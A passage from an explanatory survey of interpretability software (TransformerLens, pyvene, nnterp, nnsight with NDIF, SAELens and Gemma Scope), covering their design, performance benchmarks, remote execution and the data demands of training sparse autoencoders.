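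Early versions of TransformerLens also couldn't split a model over several GPUs, which is desirable above about 7 billion parameters, according to Nanda's notebook. Later versions could, but the library was still meant for one machine. It was also designed for models that output a score for every token in a vocabulary. Reward models, which companies use in training to grade answers, output a single score instead, so *reward-lens* works directly with Hugging Face's code.

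### TransformerBridge

In 2024 Meyer listed several possible solutions, including a general wrapper for Hugging Face models. By 2025 the wrapper had become a project called TransformerBridge. On Manifund, Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months' work and $3,000 for a junior contributor, and said that $30,000 in total would keep the library going for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had not been involved for a while, paid for the two months. Meyer later reported funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

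TransformerLens 3.0 came out on April 17, 2026. Meyer had needed to step back by then, and Jonah Larson, another software engineer, had been the primary maintainer since February. The project's README still listed both as maintainers in June. Neither the README nor *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) identifies anyone funding the work in 2026.

TransformerBridge runs the original Hugging Face model and adds hook points to it. Each architecture needs an adapter, a file that matches the model's parts to the library's standard names. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* requires the adapter to cover the model's settings, its components and any reshaping of its weights. Where a model computes queries, keys and values together, as GPT-2 does, the bridge separates them so researchers can hook each one. Developers no longer have to rewrite the attention or MLP code, which removes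 the main source of errors.

Most old experiments need only a new loading command:

```
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
model.enable_compatibility_mode()    # applies the old weight processing
```

The second line is easy to forget. TransformerBridge leaves the weights as published unless the user asks for processing, whereas `HookedTransformer` processed them by default. The old hook names still work, so an analysis that depends on folded weights can run without an error and produce different numbers. The TransformerLens migration guide describes the new default as the biggest change in behaviour.

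Version 2 supported about 200 models. Larson says version 3.0 supports 9,000, across 48 architectures, and by June the project had passed 50 architectures. The 9,000 are models that the adapters should be able to load, and the library separately records which ones someone has verified. During testing, Meyer had spoken of "hypothetical support" for almost 5,000. *TransformerBridge Models*, the public compatibility table, warns that its checks of text quality cover only English.

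### What is still missing

At its release, TransformerBridge could not split a model across several GPUs, though the old version could. By late May, the TransformerLens documentation listed options for splitting a model among the GPUs that one program can see, but none for spreading it across several servers. Llama 3.1 405B would still be impractical at full precision because it needs more than one standard server.

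TransformerLens has weaker support for models that aren't ordinary transformers. Mamba, for instance, processes text by updating a running state and has no attention heads. TransformerBridge can load it and hook several of its parts, but the project labels this experimental. Mamba has its own tests, while the main tests used to verify other models are built around a transformer's structure and would need substantial changes to cover it.

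Writing adapters is getting easier, partly because AI can do some of it. Larson announced plans for a tool that would have Claude draft an adapter from a model's Hugging Face description. By September 2026, TransformerLens's change history listed Claude Fable 5 as co-author of an adapter for Marian, a family of translation models. The same change fixed a crash in the bridge caused by Marian's unusual way of encoding word positions.

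TransformerLens plans to remove `HookedTransformer`, which most of the published studies used, in its next major version. Users who want to rerun old experiments after that will have to convert them or keep an old copy of the library. `HookedTransformer` may also become less reliable before then. The *Contributing* guide says that the library's acceptance tests, which check that it works as a whole, are switched off because of a fault in the testing system. Anyone who changes the `HookedTransformer` code has to check by hand that older experiments still give the same results.

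## pyvene and nnterp: experiments on models left in their original code

Rewriting every architecture gave TransformerLens its uniform names, but it also created most of the maintenance work. Researchers can instead leave a model in the code its developers published and attach the experiment from outside with PyTorch hooks. In 2022 David Bau of Northeastern University released baukit, a set of utilities that shorten the code for recording and editing activations this way. Two later libraries went further: pyvene, from Stanford, lets researchers describe an intervention instead of programming it, and nnterp gives corresponding parts of different models the same names.

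### An intervention as a description

In Garçon, baukit and TransformerLens, researchers write interventions as code. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) replaces that code with a configuration, a short list of settings that specify which activation to change and how. It then adds getter hooks to the original model to save activations and setter hooks to overwrite them.

One of their examples swaps part of an activation between two sentences in GPT-2 small. "The capital of Spain is" is the base, the sentence whose run changes. "The capital of Italy is" is the source, which supplies the new values. The experiment needs six settings:

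| Setting | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 0 | The first layer |
| Component | `mlp_output` | The vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream |
| Intervention type | Vanilla | Replace the base's values with the source's |
| Unit | Position | Select places by token position |
| Location | 3 | The fourth token: "Spain" in the base, "Italy" in the source |
| Subspace | 10, 11, 12 | Only these three of the vector's 768 numbers |

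The first four settings make up the configuration, and the researcher supplies the last two with the sentences. pyvene then performs activation patching with just those three numbers. Changing the intervention type changes the experiment. For example, an addition intervention adds a vector to the existing one, and a collect intervention returns a copy without changing anything.

The format also handles experiments with several parts. In *Introduction to pyvene*, Wu (2024) takes the layer-3 vector at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the one at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and puts both into "The capital of Spain is". If the model combines them, it should continue as though the sentence were about the language of Italy. "Italian" was the fourth most likely next token, at 3.4 percent, behind "the", "a" and "not". The tutorial doesn't report the probability of "Italian"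 for the unaltered sentence, so it is unclear how much the swaps changed it.

For a larger test, Wu and colleagues repeated a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and others of where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. The prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the correct next word is "Seattle". They added random noise to the first four tokens, which cover the landmark's name, then restored the clean activations in one place at a time and measured the probability of "Seattle". With 48 layers, seven tokens and three kinds of activation, this takes 1,008 patched runs. The main experiment took about 20 lines of pyvene code, and the results matched the original study's.

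pyvene also works on recurrent networks, which run the same module once for every token. An ordinary hook fires each time the module runs, so pyvene keeps count and acts only at the chosen step. A researcher can use the same feature to intervene while a language model is writing. Wu tried this on a small story-writing model, adding a scaled-down vector for "happy" to every layer's MLP output at each step. In the resulting story, a mean man makes a girl cry over a balloon, but she gets to keep it in the end.

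### Testing a proposed algorithm

pyvene's designers came from research on causal abstraction, which tests whether a model's internals implement a proposed algorithm. Suppose the proposal is that GPT-2 works out the capital of the country in the prompt, stores it, and outputs it at the end. The stored capital is a variable in this algorithm, and the researcher guesses which activation holds it. If the guess is right, copying that activation from the Italian sentence into the Spanish one should make the model answer "Rome". The researcher tries this on many pairs of sentences and calculates the interchange intervention accuracy:

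IIA = pairs where the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts / all pairs tested

A low score means that the variable is somewhere else, or that the model uses a different algorithm.

Guessing is difficult because a variable may be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find it. In its simplest form, DAS learns a single direction r, a vector of length 1, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it:

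h′ = h_base + (r·h_source − r·h_base) r

Here r·h measures how far the activation h extends in direction r. The new activation h′ matches the source along r and the base in every direction perpendicular to r. During training, pyvene makes the swap, compares the model's output with the answer the algorithm predicts, and adjusts r to bring them closer, while the model's weights stay fixed. DAS is an intervention type in pyvene, so a researcher can switch to it from an ordinary swap by changing the type and choosing the number of dimensions. Because training selects whichever direction makes the swap succeed, a high score means little unless it also holds for sentences outside the training set.

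Wu and colleagues used DAS to look for grammatical gender in Pythia-6.9B, an open model. The sentences followed the pattern "John walked because he" and "Sarah walked because she", with 57 different names. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the gender from an activation. The probe was right 100 percent of the time at almost every layer and token position, but DAS found far fewer places where a swap reliably changed the pronoun. Probing alone would not have shown which places affected the model's answer, because the gender was also readable in many that seem to have had no effect.

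Researchers have since begun to compare interpretability methods by how well they find variables like these. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with four tasks and five models that gives higher scores to methods that precisely locate causal pathways or specific variables. Developers of both pyvene and nnsight co-wrote the paper.

### Saving and sharing

pyvene can save an intervention to a file or upload it to Hugging Face, where other researchers can download it. The file holds the configuration and anything the intervention learned in training. For a one-dimensional DAS intervention on GPT-2 small, that is a direction of just 768 numbers. The recipient loads the model separately and applies the intervention to it.

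The file doesn't include the source sentences, so repeating a swap also requires the original data. Researchers can write their own function when no built-in type fits, but Wu promises saving and loading only for the built-in types. The most unusual experiments may therefore be the hardest to share, and they are probably also the hardest to reconstruct from a paper.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that supporting complex interventions makes pyvene less efficient, and in 2024 they had not yet worked out how to scale it across several GPUs and machines. Wu later made a version that runs on nnsight, which lets researchers use large models on a shared server.

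### Different names in every model

pyvene doesn't reimplement anything, so it avoids the main source of errors in the old TransformerLens. Stanford NLP, the group that publishes it, says it works on any PyTorch model, including Mamba and image networks. But someone still has to specify where a component such as `mlp_output` is in each architecture. In Wu's example of how to do this for Google's Flan-T5, the name `attention_input` points to the attention layer's output, apparently by mistake. The input and output have the same shape, so an experiment that used the wrong one could run without an error.

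In November 2025, Dumas described a trade-off between TransformerLens and nnsight. TransformerLens used the same names across models, but this required manual work and introduced slight numerical differences from the original models. nnsight runs a researcher's operations inside the original Hugging Face model, so it keeps the model's exact behaviour but also its original names, which vary between models. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other.

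Updates to the original code can cause less obvious problems. In version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a kind of list. Dumas says this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code written for the old version usually took the first item in the tuple, which held the activations for all the prompts. In the new version, the same code gets the activations for only the first prompt, so an intervention meant for 32 prompts could change just one.

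### How nnterp works

nnterp is a thin layer on top of nnsight. For each architecture it has a table that matches the original names to a standard set based on Llama's, so GPT-2's `transformer.h` becomes `layers` and its `attn` becomes `self_attn`. The model's own code still does all the computing. A researcher can write `layers_output[5]` to read or replace the output of layer 5 in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma, and gets the activations whether or not the model wraps them in a tuple. Dumas reports that this works for more than 50 model variants. The original names remain available, and users can add a table for a model of their own.

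When a model loads, nnterp runs a short series of tests to check that:

- the outputs of the renamed parts have the expected shapes;
- the attention weights add up to 1, if the user has asked for access to them;
- interventions change the model's output;
- skipping a layer, by passing its input straight on as its output, preserves the causal order of the computation.

These tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the day that version was released. According to the nnterp documentation, an untested architecture that loads successfully is "probably working correctly". That is reasonable for a first look at a model, but Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and warns that subtle errors can get through. A shape check would miss an input-output mix-up like the one in the Flan-T5 example. Researchers can also run the full test suite on their own models.

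nnterp standardises fewer values than TransformerLens. It covers the inputs and outputs of each layer, attention block and MLP, plus the attention weights in most supported models, which makes seven per layer. TransformerLens has 17 in GPT-2 small. To patch a single attention head, as Nanda did in the Mary and John demonstration, an nnterp user has to go back to nnsight and the model's original names. The project page also lists queries, keys, values and help with gradients as features still to add. Access to attention weights requires a slower version of attention and depends on the name of a variable inside Hugging Face's code, so an update can break it.

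Researchers sometimes need processed weights rather than exact agreement with the original model. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends them for direct logit attribution and the logit lens, because TransformerLens' versions of these methods assume that LayerNorm has been folded in. nnterp's logit lens doesn't need this folding because it runs the model's own final normalisation before calculating the token scores. Like nnterp, TransformerBridge puts standard names on the original code, which has narrowed the difference between the libraries.

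### Does the choice affect speed?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared baukit, pyvene, TransformerLens and their own nnsight on three models with between 1.5 and 8.5 billion parameters. On one machine with four H100 GPUs, they measured how long each library took to load the model and then to run activation patching on a batch of 32 Mary-and-John sentences. The table gives the average times in seconds.

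| | Loading: GPT2-XL | Loading: Gemma-7B | Loading: Llama-3.1-8B | Patching: GPT2-XL | Patching: Gemma-7B | Patching: Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

TransformerLens took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long to load a model as the other libraries, probably because it was converting the weights to its own format. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this the only exception to comparable times, but in their figures TransformerLens also took almost three times as long to patch GPT2-XL. It was slightly faster than the others at patching the two larger models.

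For most experiments these differences are small. At the measured speeds, patching each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads in turn would take about six minutes with any of the four libraries, so an extra 15 seconds of loading hardly matters. The delay matters more to someone who often restarts a notebook to try new ideas. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library for its features and ease of use. They had an interest in the outcome, but the results gave nnsight no clear advantage.

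The comparison predates TransformerBridge, which does not convert the weights by default. *TDHook* (2025), a paper presenting another interpretability library, found that the conversion also used extra memory, which became a problem as models grew.

A newer test points to a much larger gap between all these libraries and software built on an inference engine. *vLLM-Lens* reports a test in which a 30-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 responses while each tool saved the residual stream at one layer. The paper's plug-in was 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens and 10.6 times as fast as the version of nnsight that runs on vLLM. The paper doesn't give the TransformerLens version, and the test left out pyvene and baukit. The nnsight result was already going out of date, because in a provisional test a forthcoming version matched the plug-in on one GPU and took 1.9 times as long on four. The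 task also favours an inference engine because it involves writing long responses, whereas the earlier task, patching a short prompt, requires only a few passes through the model.

Neuronpedia has tried to combine this speed with uniform names. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes a library that runs on vLLM and offers 34 standard hook points across architectures. Lin reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open model, although a demonstration of one method ran only about seven times faster. Neuronpedia also compared the library's outputs with those of other interpretability engines on more than 50 models, found several errors in the other engines, and helped to fix them.

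## nnsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric: remote experiments on shared models

A team at Northeastern University runs Llama 3.1 405B and other large open-weight models for researchers who lack the hardware. Researchers write an experiment on their own computer with nnsight, a free Python library, and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NDIF runs the experiment on a shared copy of the model and returns the results. It is the nearest public counterpart to Anthropic's Garçon. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built both the library and the service. To support the case for these tools, they surveyed 184 papers and found that most recent work used models far weaker than the best open ones.

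nnsight also works without the service. On a researcher's own machine it does much the same job as pyvene or TransformerLens.

### Writing an experiment before the model runs

Instead of writing and attaching hooks, an nnsight user opens a tracing context, a block of Python in which the researcher refers to the model's internal values as though they already existed. The experiment that makes Llama 3.1 8B complete "The truth is the" with "lie" looks roughly like this:

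```
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")
projection = model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    projection.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    scores = model.output.save()
```

`down_proj` is the matrix that converts the MLP's neurons into a vector for the residual stream, so its input holds the activations of all 14,336 neurons in that layer. The first line inside the block sets three of those activations to 10 at the last token, and the second saves the model's output.

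The design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe uses deferred execution: nnsight waits until the block ends to run these lines. Until then, it gives the researcher a placeholder for each internal value and records every operation on it. It then runs the recorded operations together with the model. The researcher has to mark results with `.save()`, because nnsight deletes every other value as soon as no remaining step needs it.

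Because nnsight defers execution, a mistake may not surface until the model runs. nnsight can catch some mistakes earlier by first trying the experiment on fake tensors, which have a shape and a number type but no contents. This would expose a request for neuron 20,000 in a layer with 14,336, but not a request for the wrong layer, since the layers all have the same shape.

The researcher's computer doesn't need the weights either. nnsight downloads the model's configuration and builds an empty version with the names and shapes of all its parts, so a laptop can prepare an experiment for a model hundreds of times larger than its memory.

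### The intervention graph

The record that nnsight builds is an intervention graph. Its definition starts with the model, represented as a graph in which variable nodes (V) hold values and apply nodes (A) perform operations on them. In nnsight, each apply node corresponds to a PyTorch module. Arrows run from a value to the operation that uses it, and from an operation to the value it produces.

The researcher's experiment is a second graph of the same form, with its own values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of arrow connect it to the model:

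- A getter runs from a value in the model to an operation in the experiment, so getters are a subset of V × A′.
- A setter runs from a value in the experiment to an operation in the model, so setters are a subset of V′ × A.

In the example, a getter reads the neuron activations into the experiment, where one operation overwrites three of them. A setter then passes the altered activations to `down_proj` in place of the originals, and another getter collects the final scores.

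The combined graph must not contain a cycle, because a cycle would require the model to use a value before computing it. For every getter from v to a′ and every setter from v′ to a in the same intervention, there must be no path from a to v, or from v′ to a′. The three-neuron intervention meets this condition because no path leads from `down_proj` back to the neurons that feed it. Using the model's answer to set those neurons in the same run would create a cycle, because the answer depends on them.

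The rule applies to each intervention separately. The example changes layer 16 and then reads the final scores, so there is a path from its setter to its second getter. This path is harmless because the experiment saves the scores without feeding them back.

Using a model's answer to change its neurons requires running the model twice. nnsight's sessions support this by bundling several runs into a single request, where later runs can use values from earlier ones. A session can also contain a training loop, so a researcher could train a probe on activations from Llama 3.1 405B and download only the finished probe, without storing terabytes of activations.

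Because the graph is a list of operations rather than a running program, nnsight can save it as JSON, a standard text format. Researchers can keep the file with their results, and another group can run it without rebuilding the original computing setup.

### From the notebook to the GPUs and back

The setting `remote=True` sends the experiment to NDIF, and removing it runs the same experiment locally. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe what happened to a remote request in the original system:

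1. nnsight converted the graph to JSON and sent it to NDIF's web server.
2. The server put the request in a queue and routed it to the right model.
3. If the model was split into shards across several GPUs, the first shard passed a complete copy of the graph to the others. They all waited until everyone had it.
4. The shards ran the model together. Whenever the experiment needed a value that was divided among them, they assembled the whole tensor, applied the researcher's operations and divided it up again.
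5. The first shard collected the saved values, put them in storage and notified the researcher's computer, which downloaded them into the notebook.

The fourth step handles layers that are split across GPUs, which break simple hook code on large models. Each layer of Llama 3.1 405B has 53,248 MLP neurons, so with eight shards each GPU would hold 6,656. A researcher can ask for neuron 10,000 without knowing that it is on the second GPU.

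Researchers download saved values over the internet, so it helps to reduce them on the server first, as Garçon's users did. Llama 3.1 outputs a score for each of about 128,000 tokens at every position. At 16 bits per score, the output for a 1,024-token prompt is about 263 MB. A researcher who only wants the most likely next token can find it inside the tracing context and download a single number.

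### Sharing one loaded copy

Co-tenancy makes the service affordable because many researchers share the cost of one loaded model. NDIF removes each experiment's hooks after the run, so one person's changes don't affect the next person's results. Anyone who wants to work with the weights gets a copy.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, which they write is unsafe to share because it runs whatever code a researcher sends, so that each user needs a separate instance of the model. But Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) state in *Garcon* that several users may share a server. Their account is better evidence of how the tool worked, because they built it and used it daily.

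Safety is still a concern because a user's probe could damage the weights everyone else is using or look at a colleague's saved data. A server that accepts only a graph of known tensor operations gives a careless or hostile user far fewer ways to cause harm.

Although users shared a model, NDIF handled their requests one after another in the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested. Combining several people's experiments in a single pass was still a plan. A long job would therefore have delayed everyone behind it, as it presumably did on Garçon.

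They measured the effect with up to 100 simulated users, who repeatedly asked for the output of a random layer of Llama 3.1 8B on a prompt of at most 24 tokens. The model ran on one 48 GB GPU. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. These requests were about as small as an experiment can be, so a queue of real experiments would probably move more slowly.

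### When remote execution saves time

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also compared NDIF with a server reserved for one researcher. They tested eight sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Both systems ran on four H100 GPUs and repeated the task from the library comparison, patching a batch of 32 Mary-and-John sentences. The table gives average times in seconds for six of the sizes. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how many batches a researcher would have to run before the reserved server became faster overall.

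| Parameters | Reserved server: loading | Reserved server: patching | NDIF: setup | NDIF: patching | Batches until the reserved server is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.24 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 1.87 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 5 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 30 billion | 11.34 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 29 |
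| 66 billion | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 28 |

Loading time on the reserved server grew almost in proportion to model size. NDIF had already loaded the models, so setup took less than half a second at every size. Network communication added a roughly constant 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to each batch, except on the largest model, where NDIF took 0.85 seconds longer.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution improves running time for models of about 3 billion parameters or more, but the reported times don't fit that threshold. Patching alone was slower over NDIF at every model size. When the time to load the model once is added to the time to patch one batch, NDIF was already faster at 1.3 billion parameters, taking 1.0 seconds compared with 1.3 seconds without it.

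NDIF's advantage therefore depends on how much work a researcher does before reloading the model. A researcher with four H100s who loads OPT-66B once and patches batches all afternoon would finish sooner without NDIF, but one who keeps restarting a notebook would save over 20 seconds per restart by using it. With Llama 3.1 70B, which took 44 seconds to load, the reserved server needed 114 batches to catch up with NDIF. Using a session to put many batches into one request could make NDIF faster, while waiting in the queue would make it slower.

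This comparison is irrelevant to most of NDIF's intended users because they don't have four H100s. The delay matters more to them. Working remotely adds less than a second per request, which is fast enough for exploratory work when the queue is short.

### Petals, a different way to share

Petals, a 2023 system, instead splits a large model across volunteers' computers, each of which hosts a few layers. A prompt passes through a chain of these computers until every layer has processed it. To change an activation, a researcher receives it from the network, alters it on their own computer, and sends it back to pass through the remaining layers.

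Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on the same GPU, over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. The two systems were about equally fast on plain inference, where the user sends text and gets the final hidden states back. NDIF was much faster on activation patching because it changed the activations and calculated the logit differences on the server.

The amount of data transferred explains the result. NDIF returns 32 numbers for 32 prompts, whether each has 20 tokens or 1,024. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 70B, the residual vectors at one layer come to about 10 MB for the shorter prompts, which would take 0.2 seconds in each direction on that network. For the longer prompts they come to 537 MB, which would take nine seconds each way.

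Petals was designed mainly for ordinary inference, so patching was an unfavourable test for it. It keeps the researcher's code on the researcher's own machine, so nobody else has to trust that code. NDIF is faster because it runs strangers' experiments on its own servers, which made the safety of the intervention graph very important.

### Real values instead of a recorded graph

Newer versions of nnsight work differently from the version the paper describes. According to the nnsight guide for AI agents, the library now extracts the code inside the tracing context, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. If the code reads the output of layer 5, for example, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The thread then receives the actual tensor, and the model continues with any changes the code has made. Google DeepMind's Mishax library works similarly, with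 the model pausing at each tagged value.

The change seems to have come with version 0.5, and NDIF's *Releases* (2026) shows that the library had reached 0.5.15 by mid-January 2026. Some later descriptions are out of date. In April 2026, *vLLM-Lens* still referred to nnsight's "intervention graph approach", which the vLLM-Lens developers had found hard to debug.

With real values, researchers can use an ordinary `if` statement to intervene only when an activation passes some threshold, which was impossible when the block contained only placeholders. They can also print values, and error messages point to the line the researcher wrote rather than to nnsight's own code.

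The new design also requires code to request values in the order the model computes them. The graph let researchers refer to layers in any order, as long as they didn't create a cycle. Now, if the code requests layer 5 and then layer 2, it gets stuck or stops with an error, because layer 2 has already run. Researchers who need both orders can put the requests in separate threads.

According to the guide, if a loop covers every token the model generates and has no fixed limit, nnsight skips all the code after the loop and gives only a warning. In a notebook, a variable that the skipped code should have updated could still hold its value from an earlier experiment, and the researcher might analyse the wrong data.

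nnsight can now reach values inside a module as well, so researchers no longer have to rewrite the module by hand. With the `.source` attribute, nnsight rewrites it automatically and gives every operation a name. Printing the source of an attention layer shows these names beside the original code, and the researcher can then read or replace the result of any of them. The names come from the developers' code, so an experiment that uses them may need changes when that code does.

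The old argument for safe sharing is harder to apply to this design. According to the guide, print statements in a remote experiment come back as log messages while it runs, which implies that NDIF executes the researcher's Python and not just a list of approved tensor operations. In this respect, nnsight has become more like Garçon. A public service that runs users' code has to restrict it in other ways, such as limiting the libraries it can use or isolating it from other users' data.

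### Running on vLLM

nnsight also works with the inference engine vLLM. Researchers write much the same kind of tracing context and can change activations while the model generates text. They can also set vLLM's options, such as the number of GPUs that share each layer.

This version was still immature in early 2026. *vLLM-Lens* reports that it was slow and couldn't use pipeline parallelism, in which different machines hold different layers. In tests on several servers, it ran out of memory with small models and just over 100 samples. A much faster replacement was already being tested, so these results are weak evidence about the current release. The tests also didn't cover NDIF's remote service.

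By late November 2026, nnsight had reached version 0.8.4. According to its project page, it works with any PyTorch model and includes wrappers for language models, image generators and vLLM. The project also publishes instructions for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex on using the library, so a researcher can describe an experiment and have an agent write the tracing code.

### NDIF's models, users and funding

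The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds NDIF, and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois provides the computers. David Bau, the creator of baukit, directs the project. NDIF lists four other professors and four staff members, three of whom are software engineers. The project runs workshops with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, the service's home page in June 2026, lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each, for a total of 32 GPUs. It features four models, labelled either "hot" or "warm":

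| Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | Hot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | Warm |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | Warm |

Hot models are presumably ready to use, while NDIF has to load warm ones on request. It can't keep every model loaded because the eight H200s have about 1.1 TB of memory in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB of that, which doesn't leave enough room for DeepSeek R1. The largest models, for which outsiders most need the service, are therefore the most likely to involve a wait. The speed tests don't include this wait because they assumed that NDIF had already loaded the model.

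None of the four was new by then, as the Llama models date from July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 from January 2025. NDIF also offers to deploy other models on demand, and its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* includes gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. The *vLLM-Lens* tests on Kimi K2.5 used four servers with four H100s each. Keeping several models of that size available would be hard for a public service with one large server.

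The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded computers are only for research and education users who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one. Others can use nnsight on their own hardware. NDIF has also published the server software, so a university or company elsewhere could set up its own service. People who don't write code can run some experiments on NDIF's models through Workbench, a website.

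By June 2026 the project counted more than 110 published papers that used nnsight or NDIF, and over 1,200 members in its online chat group. The number of papers shows that researchers find the tools useful. But a study of GPT-2 run locally on a laptop counts the same as one of Llama 3.1 405B run on NDIF's servers, so the total doesn't show how far the service has moved research towards larger models. The home page also gives no usage limits or record of downtime, which would matter to anyone planning months of experiments on a shared machine.

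### Could companies offer the same access?

NDIF can host only open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that the design would also suit companies that keep their weights secret, because researchers send their experiments to the model. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) presents the system as a way to address the drawbacks of both publishing weights and offering only a closed API, which keeps independent scientists from examining the model.

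Garçon supports the technical half of this argument by showing that a company can build such a server for its own models, but opening the server to outsiders would be harder.

The freedom that researchers value in nnsight could also expose a model's weights. A researcher can apply any of the model's layers to a tensor of their choice, which is how the guide implements the logit lens. Many of these layers multiply their input by a weight matrix, so if a researcher fed one the identity matrix, which has ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it would output its weights. Repeating this for every such layer would copy most of the model.

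A company would have to block such requests and limit how much data each user could download, and every restriction would rule out some legitimate experiments. It would also have to decide how much of the architecture to reveal, since nnsight currently needs the names and shapes of all the model's parts. A short list of approved access points, like Garçon's probe points, would reveal less and still allow activation patching, probes and many other common methods.

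## SAELens and Gemma Scope: training feature dictionaries or downloading them

Researchers who can record a model's activations still need a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features in them, which they can train or download. SAELens, a free Python library, handles the training, but collecting enough activations takes a lot of computing resources for all except small models. Google DeepMind did that work for its open-weight Gemma models and published thousands of trained SAEs under the name Gemma Scope.

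### How an SAE works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the biases b. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the decoder sums the active features' directions, weighted by their strengths. GPT-2 small's vectors have 768 numbers, so a dictionary eight times as wide has 6,144 features and about 9.4 million weights.

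The activation function σ determines which features stay on. Three are in common use:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, and each feature has its own learned threshold.

Suppose the encoder scores four features at 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. ReLU keeps the first three, TopK with k = 1 keeps only the first, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps the first two.

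Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the training loss in a form that covers all three:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z) + αL_aux

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, as in the simpler loss given earlier. For ReLU, S is usually the sum of the feature strengths, which also pushes down the strengths of features that should be on. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses JumpReLU and instead penalises the number of active features, called L0, so strong and weak features are penalised equally. L0 changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient and training uses an approximate one. TopK fixes L0 in advance and needs no penalty. The optional last term, L_aux, helps to revive features that have stopped activating.

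### Why training needs so much storage

An SAE is shallow, so each training step is quick, but training also uses up activations quickly. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* says a useful SAE on a smaller model needs tens of millions of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

The activations should also arrive in random order. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so a small batch taken straight from the model might cover a single football report. Shuffling makes each training batch more varied, but the software has to store activations before it can shuffle them.

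Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, in a joint report with colleagues from five organisations, give a figure for the storage this takes: over 130 TB for one billion tokens from all layers of a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The model, Llama 3.2 1B, has 16 layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. The group was training transcoders, which learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it needed both. At 2 bytes per number, the calculation is:

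16 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes × 2 (input and output) = 131,072 bytes per token

131,072 bytes × 10⁹ tokens = 131 TB

The text itself would take up about 4 GB, at four bytes per token. An ordinary SAE reads only one place in the model and needs much less space than a full set of transcoders, as the table shows for the same Llama model.

| Activations stored | 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
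|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after one layer | 4.1 GB | 4.1 TB |
| MLP inputs and outputs at all 16 layers | 131 GB | 131 TB |

### Cheaper ways to supply the data

Most researchers can avoid the right-hand column by using a rolling buffer. The software runs the model on text, fills the buffer with activations from a million or more tokens, shuffles them and draws training batches. When the buffer runs low, the software refills it by running the model on more text. For one layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the buffer would fit easily on a single research GPU.

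The transcoder library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, does not use the buffer. It computes the activations for each batch when it needs them and then discards them. This saves memory and simplifies the code, but it prevents shuffling.

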